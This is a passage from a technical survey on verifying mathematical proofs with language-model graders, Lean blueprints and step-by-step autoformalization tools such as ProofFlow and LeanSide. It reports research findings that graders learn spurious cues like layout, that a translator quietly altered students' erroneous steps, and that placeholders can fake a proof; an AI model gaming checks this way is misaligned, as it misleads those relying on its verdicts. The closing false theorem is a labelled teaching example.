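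This is good evidence that models judge a claim better away from a plausible argument for it. But the system was solving problems, not grading proofs. A solver with no access to the original proof can establish that a lemma is true, but not whether the submitted proof of it works. Lemma 5.1 in the olympiad example is true, so this method would prove it and miss the false inference from Lemma 4.2. A module checker has to read the submitted proof, so it is exposed to whatever makes that proof persuasive.

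Dang and colleagues also found that a more accurate grader can be less useful. They compared a very strict grader with a version of it that also saw three attempted solutions to the same problem. The second grader matched human grades more closely, with an accuracy of 50% against 28%. But it gave high marks to 27% of the flawed proofs, compared with 17% for the strict grader, and the solver did better with the strict one. A false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false rejection only makes the solver keep working. False rejections waste a human author's time, however, so the best balance between recall and precision depends on who receives the reports.

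### Imperfect labels and misleading cues

All these experiments compare a grader with human labels, which also contain errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions on a 0-to-7 scale. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. The experts still agreed with each other more than any of the study's 20 models, including recent ones, agreed with the human grades.

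Ospanov and colleagues made the 48 solutions by planting errors in correct proofs, so they knew what each error was and where it occurred. They did not compare formats, but writing the same flawed proofs both as prose and as modules would allow a controlled test, which is still missing for human readers and for models. They also improved grading without dividing the proof. A model writes an argument for each of the eight possible grades, then repeatedly judges which argument is fairest. This raised agreement with the experts by 26% over the best earlier method.

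Labels can also mislead if they correlate with something other than the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", accepts it if the proof contains a line of three dashes, and rejects everything else. The rule judged 65% of the proofs in a widely used test set correctly and beat GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes.

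A grader trained on such data could learn to reward a proof's layout. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a model to grade proofs, it got better at matching the human labels. But on problems with a known numerical answer, the solutions it accepted were hardly more likely to have the right answer than before. They suspect it had mostly learned to recognize poor proof style, such as missing justifications.

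Prompt wording also has a large effect. Of the proofs that an untrained model accepted, 18% were correct with one prompt and 58% with another. On Hard2Verify, the baseline used the benchmark creators' prompt, and a better prompt might have narrowed the pipeline's lead.

Rewriting every proof as modules gives all the proofs the same layout, so cues such as the dashes should not reach the module checks. The calibrator still reads the original proof, including the dashes.

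## Blueprints that link informal statements to formal ones

Formalizing a research proof can take years, and a blueprint is useful in the meantime. It breaks the proof into many small definitions and lemmas written in ordinary mathematical prose, links each one to its formal counterpart once it exists, and shows them all in a coloured dependency graph. A reader can rely on Lean for the formalized lemmas and read the prose for the others.

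Lean projects usually write their blueprints with Patrick Massot's program leanblueprint. According to its documentation, *Lean blueprints* on PyPI, the program began in 2020 with the Sphere Eversion Project, which formalized a proof that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing it. *Coordinating large formalization projects* (Massot, 2025) lists 36 projects that had used it by September 2025.

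### One proposition and its macros

The source of a blueprint is a file in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which most mathematicians write their papers, with a few extra commands called macros. Here is Proposition 3 from the earlier proof that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3:

```
\begin{proposition}\label{prop:three}
  \lean{three_dvd_sq_sub_one}
  \leanok
  Let p be a prime number greater than 3. Then 3 divides p² − 1.
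\end{proposition}

\begin{proof}
  \uses{prop:consecutive}
  By Proposition \ref{prop:consecutive}, 3 divides one of p − 1, p, p + 1.
  It does not divide p, so it divides (p − 1)(p + 1) = p² − 1.
\end{proof}
```

The Lean file of the same project contains its formal counterpart:

```
theorem three_dvd_sq_sub_one (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 3 < p) :
    3 ∣ p ^ 2 - 1 := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, and other proofs may use it. Four macros matter most:

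- `\lean` gives the name of the formal counterpart.
- `\leanok` claims that someone has formalized the part in which it stands. Here the statement has one and the proof does not, because the Lean proof is still `sorry`.
- `\uses` lists the labels of other entries. In a statement, these are the definitions needed to understand it. In a proof, they are the definitions and results on which the proof relies. The program draws the dependency graph from these lists.
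- `\notready` marks a statement whose prose needs more work before anyone tries to formalize it.

The ordinary LaTeX command `\ref` only prints a number, and leanblueprint does not use it to draw arrows. In *CFP*, Han (2023) asked the Lean community how to improve blueprints, and Massot replied that collecting the references automatically would miss many links. Johan Commelin, a mathematician who has led Lean formalizations, added that authors almost never use `\ref` for definitions and sometimes cite results the argument does not use, such as a later theorem that resembles the current one.

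### How the marks colour the graph

Each entry becomes a node in the graph. The border of a node shows the state of the statement, and the fill shows the state of the proof:

| Colour | Border | Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | The author marked the statement `\notready` | (not used) |
| Blue | The statement is ready to formalize | The proof is ready to formalize |
| Green | The statement is formalized | The proof is formalized |
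| Dark green | The result is already in Mathlib, Lean's main library | The proof is formalized, and so is everything it depends on |

Suppose the project has formalized everything except the proof of Proposition 3. The fills would then be:

```
               Theorem: green
              /              \
   Prop. 2: dark green     Prop. 3: blue
      /            \          /
Lemma 2.1:          Prop. 1:
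dark green          dark green
```

The theorem is green because its own Lean proof, which combines Propositions 2 and 3, is complete. Proposition 3 has no formal proof yet, so the theorem isn't dark green. When someone proves Proposition 3 in Lean and adds the second `\leanok`, both nodes turn dark green.

### Which marks a machine checks

In leanblueprint, the colours depend on what the authors have typed, although they look like a report from Lean. The documentation describes only one automatic comparison with the Lean code, a command called `checkdecls`, which tests whether every name in a `\lean` macro exists in the project or in a library that the project uses. In an example from *Writing the blueprint* (Degenne, 2025), `maximal_ineq` is misspelled as `maximal_ineqd`, and the command reports that the second name is missing. The command would find nothing wrong if an author linked Proposition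 3 to a Lean theorem that 2 + 2 = 4.

Lean checks the formal proofs, but leanblueprint does not check with Lean that a proof is complete before colouring its node. If an author adds `\leanok` to the proof of Proposition 3 while the Lean proof is still `sorry`, the node turns dark green anyway. Degenne also warns that a lemma from Mathlib, though already proved, appears unproved unless the blueprint contains a proof, even an empty one, with `\leanok` in it.

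The `\uses` lists are also claims made by the author, and leaving out a dependency can do more harm than a wrong colour on one node. If the theorem's proof did not list Proposition 3, the theorem would turn dark green even though Proposition 3 was unproved.

Authors sometimes leave out dependencies on purpose. In the replies to Han, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he had removed some links to core definitions because they cluttered the graph. A month later, Massot (2024), in *blueprint changes*, announced that the program now hides redundant arrows by default, so authors can list every dependency without cluttering the graph. Authors can still be tempted to simplify the graph, though. Degenne proposed replacing a definition's many simple consequences with one artificial lemma that stands for all of them, and acknowledged that the graph then no longer shows which consequence a proof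 uses.

Commelin told Han that nothing guaranteed that the `\uses` graph was free of cycles. Massot confirmed that the program did not check for them and said a check would be easy to write. The documentation of version 0.0.18 still doesn't mention a check, so a grader should not assume that there is one.

If Lean has accepted complete proofs of every node in a cycle, the cycle must be a mistake in the `\uses` lists, since Lean rejects circular proofs. If the nodes exist only in prose, the argument itself may be circular.

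### Extracting the graph from Lean

*LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) is an add-on to leanblueprint that fills in most of the marks from the Lean code. Users tag each Lean theorem or definition that belongs in the blueprint, and the tag can also hold the prose statement and proof. To find what a tagged theorem uses, the program follows its Lean proof through any untagged helper lemmas until it reaches other tagged results or axioms. If it finds a `sorry` on the way, it does not mark the proof with `\leanok`.

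The search stops at tagged results. In the example, the theorem would still get its mark while Proposition 3 is unproved, because Proposition 3 has its own node. The mark means the same as ordinary green in leanblueprint, but it comes from the Lean code.

| Mark | With leanblueprint alone | With LeanArchitect |
|---|---|---|
| `\lean` | A command checks that the name exists | The program takes the name from the tagged Lean code |
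| `\leanok` on a statement | Author's claim | The program checks that the statement contains no `sorry` |
| `\leanok` on a proof | Author's claim | The program checks for `sorry` as far as the next tagged results |
| `\uses` | Author's claim | The program infers the list, and the author may add or exclude entries |
| `\notready` | Author's claim | Author's claim |
| Prose and Lean say the same thing | Nobody checks automatically | Nobody checks automatically |

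The second row involves a small loss, because LeanArchitect's mark records only that the statement is complete. A grader can no longer take it as a sign that a person approved the wording. In the discussion that Han started, Tao explained that `\leanok` on a statement meant that the formal version was satisfactory and not a placeholder. He expected this judgment to be hard to automate, because a first attempt can compile without expressing what one wants to prove.

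The inferred graph cannot record circular reasoning among formal proofs, because a Lean proof can use only results that Lean has already accepted. A loop may still appear if one node stands for two Lean theorems and the first is used to prove another node, which is then used to prove the second. Authors can also add dependencies by hand, and they still have to for nodes that exist only in prose.

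Zhu and colleagues ran a conversion script on five existing projects and compared the old graphs with the inferred ones. The blueprint for Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, contained a lemma that no proof used, because the Lean code relied on a closely related one. The Brownian motion blueprint was missing an arrow, so a lemma that was in use looked unused. The Infinity Cosmos blueprint had `\leanok` and `\uses` on statements but not on proofs. These mistakes did not affect the mathematics, but a grader working from the old graphs would have read an unused lemma and might have skipped one that a proof needed.

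*Verso Blueprint* (leanprover, 2026), a newer package from the organization that maintains Lean, replaces LaTeX with Verso, a system for writing documents inside Lean. An author can link an entry to Lean by writing the code next to the prose, tagging code elsewhere in the project, or naming an existing theorem. The program computes progress from the linked code, including any `sorry`, and produces a progress summary beside the graph. Authors can also assign an owner and a priority to a theorem. They still mark dependencies in the prose with a command called `uses`.

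Its main drawback is that it makes contributing harder for people who don't know Lean. Massot chose LaTeX to avoid this problem, because it lets them copy text from a paper and edit it in any program.

### Dividing the work

Blueprints are older than the software for writing them. After the referees failed to certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, Hales wrote *Dense Sphere Packings: A Blueprint for Formal Proofs* to guide its formalization, the Flyspeck project. Massot reports that the project required a major refactoring of the paper proof and that 700 lemmas carried cash bounties. Only about ten people collected any, so dividing a proof into small pieces does not by itself attract many contributors. Hales also trained many people during the project, especially in Vietnam.

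The liquid tensor experiment began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen but still had doubts about. A group led by Commelin finished it in July 2022. The project's blueprint needed two dependency graphs because a single graph would have been too large to read. Massot says the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has run into the same problem.

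The best-documented case is the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa project of late 2023. Its theorem states that a limited number of shifted copies of a subgroup cover any set that grows little when its elements are added together. Tao wrote the blueprint from a nearly empty template. He rewrote the argument by hand until about halfway through, when he realized that copying passages from the paper and editing them was much faster. The formalization took about three weeks.

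In this project, small nodes let contributors prove lemmas without knowing how the main theorem was proved. While filling the last `sorry`, Tao needed a simple lemma that did not depend on the rest of the project, and Commelin supplied it in a few minutes. Another lemma took considerably more effort, but its author could also work on it independently.

This only works if every entry makes sense on its own. Degenne, who leads the Brownian motion project, tells blueprint authors to write for someone who wants to formalize one lemma without having read anything before it. A single theorem from a book therefore becomes many statements. Authors should never write "since X has property P" without naming the lemma that proves it. Lamport gives similar advice so that readers can check a step, and Barkallah and colleagues give it so that a model can check a module. Degenne wants a volunteer who claims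 a task on the project's website to be able to start work.

Massot calls it crucial that one person divides the project into pieces, states the results and reviews the contributions. Easy proofs are the simplest to delegate, and they also serve as training for newcomers.

Accounts of these projects describe reorganizing arguments more than finding errors in them. Still, an inferred dependency graph can expose an error. In the project on the prime number theorem, Tao noticed that an AI-generated proof of one result, related to a problem of Paul Erdős, did not depend on any of the surrounding lemmas. This was suspicious because those lemmas were there to prove it. The formal statement turned out to be wrong, although it compiled. A hand-written `\uses` list would probably have hidden this, because an author would have listed the lemmas that the proof was supposed to use.

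### Blueprints drafted by AI models

Since 2025, AI models have been drafting blueprints and then proving the nodes. Zhu and colleagues tried this on a version of Taylor's theorem that approximates a function of several variables near a point by a polynomial and gives the error exactly as an integral. Mathlib had only versions for one variable. GPT-5 Pro wrote a proof in prose and a Lean file in which every lemma ended in `sorry`. Aristotle, an AI system that proves theorems in Lean, then tried to fill the gaps. GPT-5 Pro revised the lemmas around the remaining gaps, and after a second attempt only three nodes were unproved.

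Some of the lemmas were false as stated because they used Lean's ordinary derivative for a function on an interval [a, b]. At a and b, that derivative also depends on how the function behaves outside the interval, so the statements should have used a derivative that considers only points in the interval. The researchers corrected the statements by hand and then proved what was left.

GPT-5 Pro did not reliably find such causes when asked to refine the blueprint, partly because Aristotle returned little more than a list of unsolved nodes, with nothing to distinguish a false lemma from a difficult one. But the graph narrowed the search to a few nodes, so the researchers did not have to inspect the whole development.

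*FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers research-level work on a larger scale. It formalizes a central result from each of 143 papers that leading theoretical computer science conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, first drafted a blueprint graph from each paper, and one of five experts compared the graph and the statement of each node with the paper. The model then proved the nodes in dependency order while an expert checked each finished node. Another expert reviewed the complete proof. The average formalization had 29.6 nodes and 1,888 lines of proof.

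The experts had to make substantive changes to a fair share of the model's drafts:

| Drafted by the model | Share that experts revised |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | 24% |
| Formal statement of the theorem | 31% |
| Formal proof | 15% |
| Prose sketch of the proof | 13% |

About 34 of the 143 blueprints and about 44 of the formal statements needed correction. The proofs needed fewer changes, which makes sense because Lean rejects a faulty proof but cannot check whether a formal statement matches the paper. A proof that Lean accepts could still need revision, because the experts also required it to follow the paper's argument. The experts belonged to the research team, and no one outside the team has counted the mistakes they missed.

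The instructions for drafting blueprints resemble those that Barkallah and colleagues gave their rewriter. They tell the model not to fill gaps in the source, and to isolate any doubtful step in a small lemma on which few others depend, so that correcting it later changes little of the graph. The figures do not show whether this helps to expose errors, because all the papers had passed peer review. Testing that would require proofs with known gaps.

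Without experts, the models did much worse. Claude Opus 5, the best at formal statements, produced an acceptable one from the prose theorem in 11.2% of cases. Given the experts' formal statement, it found a complete proof within eight attempts in 28.7%. The 11.2% figure is probably too low, because a statement counted only if an automatic search could prove it equivalent to the experts' version, and such a search can fail on a correct statement that uses different definitions. But the revision rates also suggest that the statements are the weakest part of a model-drafted blueprint.

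### Grading a proof from a half-finished blueprint

A grader who receives an unfinished blueprint should first run `#print axioms` on the main theorem. This command lists everything the theorem assumes without proof, including a `sorry` in any result it depends on. The list does not depend on the blueprint's colours, so a wrong `\leanok` or a missing `\uses` does not affect it. The command also exposes a trick that Tao foresaw, in which a contributor "proves" a node by citing the unproved placeholder for the same statement, or a later result that depends on that placeholder.

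The colours follow a looser rule for a practical reason. Yaël Dillies, who worked on the Freiman-Ruzsa project, pointed out in the 2023 discussion that under the strict rule Kevin Buzzard would not see the node for Fermat's Last Theorem turn green during his five-year grant.

If the list contains a `sorry`, the graph shows where to look. The grader's work depends on the state of each node that the theorem relies on:

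| State of the node | What Lean has established | What the grader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, with everything below it | The formal statement is true | Nothing, unless a prose proof elsewhere cites the node |
| Proved, but resting on an unproved node | The formal statement follows from the formal statements it uses | The unproved nodes below it |
| Stated in Lean but not proved | The statement is grammatical | The prose proof, and whether prose and Lean agree |
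| Prose only | Nothing | The statement, its proof and every use of it |

In the example where Proposition 3 is unproved in Lean, the grader reads its two-sentence prose proof. That proof cites Proposition 1, so the grader also checks that the prose version of Proposition 1 matches the one proved in Lean. The grader then compares the prose and formal versions of Proposition 3 and of the theorem, but doesn't need to read the proofs of Propositions 1 and 2 or of Lemma 2.1.

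Each unproved node is in effect an extra assumption of the theorem. Lean has shown that if Proposition 3 is true, then 24 divides p² − 1. If an unproved node turns out to be false, as some did in the work on Taylor's theorem, the results that depend on it lose their support, even if the graph marks them green. A different proof may still establish the theorem.

The proportion of green nodes is therefore a poor measure of how certain the theorem is. Dillies noted that people fairly often formalize the consequences of a big theorem before the theorem itself, or find that a prerequisite is harder than they expected. If 29 of 30 nodes are green, the last one may be a routine calculation or may contain all the difficulty of the proof.

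A green node is also little evidence that the prose proof beside it is complete or correct. Utensil Song, who adapted leanblueprint to the current version of Lean, observed that many blueprint proofs are empty, either because the step seemed obvious or because the author went straight to the Lean code. The Lean proof may also take a different route and so avoid a mistake in the prose. A green node is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a lemma is true, but someone grading the written argument, as in an olympiad, still has to read it.

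## Passing informal steps one by one to a proof assistant

Several research groups have tried to pass prose proofs to a proof assistant automatically, without a hand-written blueprint. Their systems use a language model to translate each step into a formal claim, run an automatic prover on the claim, and attach the result to the step as a mark or a message.

### From a sentence to a lemma

One of the test problems in *ProofFlow*, by Cabral, Do and colleagues (2025), is the theorem that the square of an odd number n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. An informal proof could read:

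> Write n = 2k + 1. Then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4k(k + 1) + 1. One of k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) = 2m for some whole number m. So n² = 8m + 1, which leaves remainder 1.

The last sentence relies on two earlier facts. In Lean, they become the hypotheses h1 and h2 (`%` gives the remainder):

```
lemma last_step (n k m : ℤ)
    (h1 : n ^ 2 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) + 1)
    (h2 : k * (k + 1) = 2 * m) :
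    n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by
  sorry
```

The prover has to replace `sorry` with a proof that Lean accepts. As in block verification, this check assumes the earlier results h1 and h2, but Lean, rather than a model, checks the reasoning.

In ProofFlow, a model first turns the proof into a dependency graph and restates each step so that it makes sense on its own. A program rejects graphs with cycles and graphs with an intermediate step that no other step uses. Other models then translate each step into a lemma that can use only the facts the step depends on, and search for its proof.

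Earlier systems usually gave the prover everything that came before the step, which lets it prove the step without following the written argument. Cabral and colleagues tried this on a proof that an arithmetic sequence with a₁ = 5 and a₃ = 11 has a₅ = 17. The written proof first works out that the common difference is 3. The prover instead derived the answer from the given values and the general formula, leaving four intermediate steps unused.

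Limiting the hypotheses keeps other facts out, but Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* that ProofFlow does not check whether a step's formal proof uses the premises it declares. The lemma above is true even without h2 because k(k + 1) is always even, and a good prover could supply that fact itself.

### What a success shows

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal claim follows from the formal hypotheses, so a wrong step is rarely accepted if it was translated faithfully. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) studies a system for students in an undergraduate linear algebra course. Students type or photograph their proofs, and the system shows them in ordinary language how it interpreted each step and whether the prover succeeded. Experts reviewed the 137 proofs that students submitted in 23 sessions and found that 56 were correct, 57 contained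 a wrong step, and 24 were sound but incomplete. The system accepted only one of the wrong steps it had translated faithfully. It had misclassified that step as a restatement of a known fact and therefore had not checked it.

Unfaithful translation was more common. The experts counted 117 wrong steps, and LeanSide changed the meaning of 22 of them. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, that made the dimensions of two matrices incompatible. Such a product does not compile in Lean, so the translator, which retries until its output compiles, corrected the slip despite instructions to preserve it. Students often found their mistake when they saw that the verified statement differed from their own, but in three cases they overlooked the change, usually because the step had a green mark.

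Even with a faithful translation, the formal proof may take a different route from the prose, as it can in a blueprint. Mao and colleagues give the example of a proposition from Euclid's *Elements*, that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid assumes the sides are unequal, cuts a piece equal to the shorter side from the longer one, and derives a contradiction. Lean also accepts a very short proof that matches the triangle with its mirror image, which establishes the theorem without checking any of Euclid's steps.

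The same can happen within a single step. The faulty sentence "Even numbers have even squares, so n is even" becomes a lemma that n is even if n² is even. The lemma is true and leaves out the faulty reason, so the prover proves it and the error goes unnoticed. To catch such cases, Mao and colleagues also require the formal proof to apply every proposition that Euclid's text cites, before the step that cites it. In one proof, the English edition they used cites Proposition I.9 for cutting a line in half, but I.9 is about cutting an angle in half, and the right proposition is I.10. A prover free to use any earlier proposition could have proved the step without exposing the wrong citation.

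### What a failure shows

A timeout means only that the search ended without a proof. Even an error message from Lean may concern the translation and not the mathematics. A failure has four common causes:

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The step is false | 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ = (a² − b²)(a − b), where the left side is three times the right | Prove the negation or find a counterexample |
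| The hypotheses leave out a needed fact | An equation that holds for the r in question, stated as if it held for every r | Add earlier facts and try again |
| The translation is wrong | P = UΣV, with U, Σ and V read as real numbers instead of matrices | Put the formal claim back into prose and compare |
| The prover is too weak | A sound step that takes an unusual route, for which the prover has no ready-made lemma | Use a stronger prover or allow more time |

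When the proofs are mostly correct, the last two causes account for most failures. Cabral and colleagues tested ProofFlow on 184 undergraduate problems. In its best configuration, 53.3% of the steps passed, 38.9% failed because of the translation, 5.6% because of the prover and 2.2% because of the informal proof. The translation caused about five in six failures. A model made these diagnoses, and student or AI proofs would contain more false steps, but a grader who treated every failure as an error in the proof would be wrong most of the time.

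A failed check is weaker evidence of a mistake when the models are weaker. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with 8 billion parameters to translate correct solutions to school word problems, sentence by sentence, for the proof assistant Isabelle. In half of the solutions, no sentence passed, even with ten attempts at each failed step. The system lets a user assume a failed step is true for now and continue, which is sensible when so many failures are false alarms.

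LeanSide did much better, but it still marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete. It rejected only 4% of the correct steps that it translated faithfully, but the average proof has more than eight steps, so these false alarms build up as they do in block verification. They came mainly from the prover, because Guo and colleagues chose fast models and supported them with a library of lemmas for the expected solutions. They expect stronger provers to reduce the false alarms.

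Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) checked directly how often a failed step is sound. In their system, *LeanPRM*, a model writes a new proof in which each prose step comes with its Lean step, so sentences don't have to be matched with code afterwards. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes remain in the proof. Lean then checks the steps in order. Those before the first failure count as correct, and the failed step and everything after it count as incorrect. If the failure is only a syntax error, a second model tries once to repair it. The second model classifies any other failure as mathematical or formal.

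Claude Opus 5 audited 99 of these proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 that Lean had accepted, but found no error in 20 of the 47 that had failed. When the second model had attributed a failure to the formalization, the failed step was usually sound, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discarded those proofs. Even in the two largest classes of failures labeled as mathematical errors, the auditor judged 13 of 30 steps sound. The auditor is also a model and may have missed some errors, but it found them far more often in the failed proofs than in the accepted ones.

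The imperfect labels were still useful. The researchers trained a small model to grade prose without Lean, using the final collection of 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. On Hard2Verify, the benchmark of AI-written competition proofs, the model reached 72.8% accuracy on whole proofs, averaged over correct and flawed ones. The same model trained on human labels for ordinary maths solutions reached 63.1%. The model trained on Lean's labels did worse on short solutions like those the human labels came from, scoring 74.9 against 83.0. The researchers did not test training on the same proofs with labels from a model instead of Lean, so the gain may come partly from training on proofs and not from Lean's labels.

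### Refuting a step and finding a gap

When the prover fails to prove a claim, ProofFlow asks it to prove the negation. If that succeeds, ProofFlow attributes the failure to the prose, and otherwise to the prover. A proved negation shows that the formal claim is false, but someone still has to compare that claim with the prose. Of the six flagged steps that Cabral and colleagues list, only the equation in the table is plainly false. Another step asserts that (X·Y)² ≤ |X|²|Y|² for vectors X and Y. This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which is always true, so the prover must have refuted a different statement. The text did have a gap, because the reason it gives fails when Y = 0.

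Mao and colleagues distinguish refutations from gaps. To refute a proof, they derive a contradiction from one of its steps, either by proving the step false whenever the theorem's hypotheses hold or by finding a case where the hypotheses hold and the step fails. For example, one step in an AI-written proof about isosceles triangles was that a certain angle was a right angle, and Lean accepted a proof that it was not. They use "gap" only for a missing step that creates no contradiction.

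Inside a proof by contradiction, proving the negation of a claim does not show that the claim is wrong. The assumptions there cannot all be true, so both the claim and its negation follow from them. Counterexamples do not have this problem, because no case satisfies contradictory assumptions.

Mao and colleagues look for gaps by dividing Euclid's text into segments that each assert one thing. In "since P and Q, therefore R", the assertion is R, and P and Q are assumptions that earlier steps should already have established. A program tries to prove each assumption and marks the ones it cannot prove. Across 92 propositions in the first three books of the *Elements*, they recorded 52 gaps: 33 unproved assumptions, 2 wrong citations in the edition, and 17 others. Most of the 17 were steps that the model gave up on and that a human expert agreed had something missing. They concede that deciding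 how large an omission must be to count as a gap is subjective.

The experts also check every division and translation before the proof search begins. This removes much of the uncertainty about bad translations, but it requires human labour that the automatic systems are meant to save.

### Checking that the steps are enough

The system in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* tests at every level whether the steps are enough to establish the goal, although it builds proofs instead of grading them. The language model only proposes sub-claims, and the provers behind TLAPS do all the proving.

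Take the claim that x = 26 if x and y are whole numbers with 0 < y < x and x + y + xy = 80. The system first asks the provers to establish the claim directly. If they fail, the model proposes sub-claims, here these two:

- Under the same assumptions, (x + 1)(y + 1) = 81.
- If 0 < y < x and (x + 1)(y + 1) = 81, then x = 26.

The provers then check that the two sub-claims together imply the original claim, before proving either one. If they do not, the model can propose others. Once the sub-claims suffice, the system treats each in the same way, breaking it down further if necessary. If it cannot prove one of them, the whole attempt fails.

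Both checks are necessary because false sub-claims can imply anything and true ones may be irrelevant. They don't guarantee progress, since a sub-claim that repeats the original claim passes the sufficiency check and is just as hard to prove. On a benchmark of 119 theorems from mathematics collections and from proofs about distributed systems, the method did consistently better than asking a model for a complete proof.

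A grader could run both checks on a structured proof, with the author's own steps as the sub-claims. Checking the Q.E.D. step would then be the sufficiency check. LeanSide does something similar for loose prose. When all of a student's steps have passed, it tries to assemble them into a proof of the theorem, and reports the proof as incomplete if it can't.

### Which layouts translate best

The most direct evidence on layout comes from Hu and colleagues, who edited 100 solutions to number theory problems by hand to suit their system. The number of solutions in which every sentence passed rose from 6 to 12. Their worked example starts from 14u ≡ 46 (mod 100), which says that 14u and 46 leave the same remainder when divided by 100. They made two kinds of change:

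- They deleted sentences that the system could not turn into a provable claim, such as "Make sure you see why this is the case."
- They moved a fact ahead of the step that needs it. The solution multiplied both sides of a congruence by 7, and only afterwards explained why that step is reversible.

Part of the gain is automatic, because a solution that contains an unprovable remark can never pass in full. The number of solutions with at least half of their sentences verified rose only from 42 to 45. Still, the edits took little effort and did not change the mathematics. A format that separates commentary from claims, as Lamport's proof sketches do, would make the deletions unnecessary.

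LeanSide's errors suggest that a proof should also declare what kind of object each name stands for. A human reader knows that U, Σ and V are matrices in a problem about matrix decompositions, but the translator sometimes misidentified them, and the student's correct step failed.

The evidence for declaring dependencies is weaker than ProofFlow's headline result suggests. ProofFlow scored 0.545 on a measure that combines faithful translation, accepted code and correct dependencies, while translating the whole proof at once scored 0.123. But the whole-proof method scores zero if its code contains a single error, whereas ProofFlow gets credit for each successful step. Counting only complete proofs that Lean accepts, ProofFlow succeeded on 37.5% and the whole-proof method on 14.1%.

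A variant of ProofFlow that gives each step all the earlier facts scored 0.417 but completed 35.3% of the proofs, almost as many as the version with declared dependencies. The version with declared dependencies automatically gets full marks for correct dependencies. With weaker models, the extra facts even helped the prover. Declared dependencies therefore matter more for checking the author's argument than for getting a proof accepted.

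### How fine a step should be

Translating a proof step by step is not always better than translating it whole. Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LeanTutor*, the forerunner of LeanSide, on proofs of basic facts about whole numbers. When the model also saw a reference solution, it successfully translated 27% of the correct proofs in one go and 18% step by step. For incorrect proofs, made by deleting a step near the end, the figures were 22% and 30%. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, but the method that copes with flawed proofs is more useful to a grader.

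Steps that are too large are hard to translate and to prove. Hu and colleagues found that long chains of equations made their model repeat itself, and they recommend dividing steps as far as possible. A model can do this instead of the author. Mao and colleagues keep each of Euclid's sentences as one visible step and have a model break it into smaller lemmas underneath until an automatic prover can prove each lemma within 30 seconds. Their system finished all 15 propositions in a test, while the same model without this method finished 6 within the limit of 12 hours per attempt.

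Reporting errors at the finer level works poorly, though. Only 61 of LeanSide's 97 messages about single steps identified the mistake in the way a human collaborator would. The others often concerned a low-level obligation that the student had never thought of as a separate step. For proofs that LeanSide could not assemble, only 3 of 13 error messages were understandable.

A strong prover creates the opposite problem, because it can accept a step that is too large for the reader. On easy problems, a student could state the conclusion with hardly any argument, and the prover would fill in the rest. To limit this, Guo and colleagues labelled the lemmas in their library that correspond to items in the course's marking scheme. If the prover needs more than one of these lemmas for a single step, LeanSide warns the student that the step is a large jump. If it needs more than two to assemble the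 proof, LeanSide treats the proof as incomplete. ProofFlow limits which facts the prover may use, but not how much reasoning it may add.

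## Where gaps can hide in a structured proof

A proof can follow every rule of its format and still fail to prove its conclusion. The rules require an author to write down premises, conclusions and citations, so the remaining gaps tend to be in whatever the rules don't cover.

### A false theorem whose modules all pass

Suppose f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on are continuous functions on [0, 1], the numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose also that for every x in this interval, the values f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x) and so on approach a limit, which we call f(x). The function f need not be continuous, but the following pseudo-formal proof concludes that it is:

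```
Theorem
  Premises:   f₁, f₂, ... are continuous on [0, 1]. For every x in [0, 1],
              fₙ(x) tends to f(x) as n grows.
  Conclusion: f is continuous on [0, 1].
  Proof:      Let a be in [0, 1] and let ε > 0. Take N from Lemma 1 for ε/3.
              Since f_N is continuous, f_N(x) is within ε/3 of f_N(a) for
              every x close enough to a. By Lemma 1, f(x) is within ε/3 of
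              f_N(x), and f(a) is within ε/3 of f_N(a).
              So f(x) is within ε of f(a).
```

Lemma 1
  Premises:   those of the Theorem, and ε > 0.
  Conclusion: There is a number N such that, for n at least N,
              fₙ(x) is within ε of f(x).
  Proof:      This is what it means for fₙ(x) to tend to f(x).
```

Lemma 1 does not specify whether N depends on x. It could mean that each x has its own N (the pointwise reading) or that a single N works for every x (the uniform reading).

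The checker of Lemma 1 will probably choose the pointwise reading, because the lemma's proof cites the definition of a limit, which fixes x before it supplies N. The lemma is true on that reading, so its module passes. The checker of the theorem takes Lemma 1 as already accepted. The theorem's proof chooses N once and uses it for a and every nearby x, which makes sense only on the uniform reading. On that reading, the argument is the standard textbook proof of a true theorem about uniform limits, so this module passes too.

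| | Lemma 1 | The theorem's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise reading of Lemma 1 | Correct | Fails, because N may be too small for x |
| Uniform reading of Lemma 1 | Fails, because there may be no such N | Correct |

The functions fₙ(x) = xⁿ are a counterexample to the theorem. Their limit f is 0 for every x below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1. For ε = 0.1, the smallest N that works is 4 at x = 0.5, 230 at x = 0.99 and 2,302 at x = 0.999. It grows without bound as x approaches 1, so no single N works for every x.

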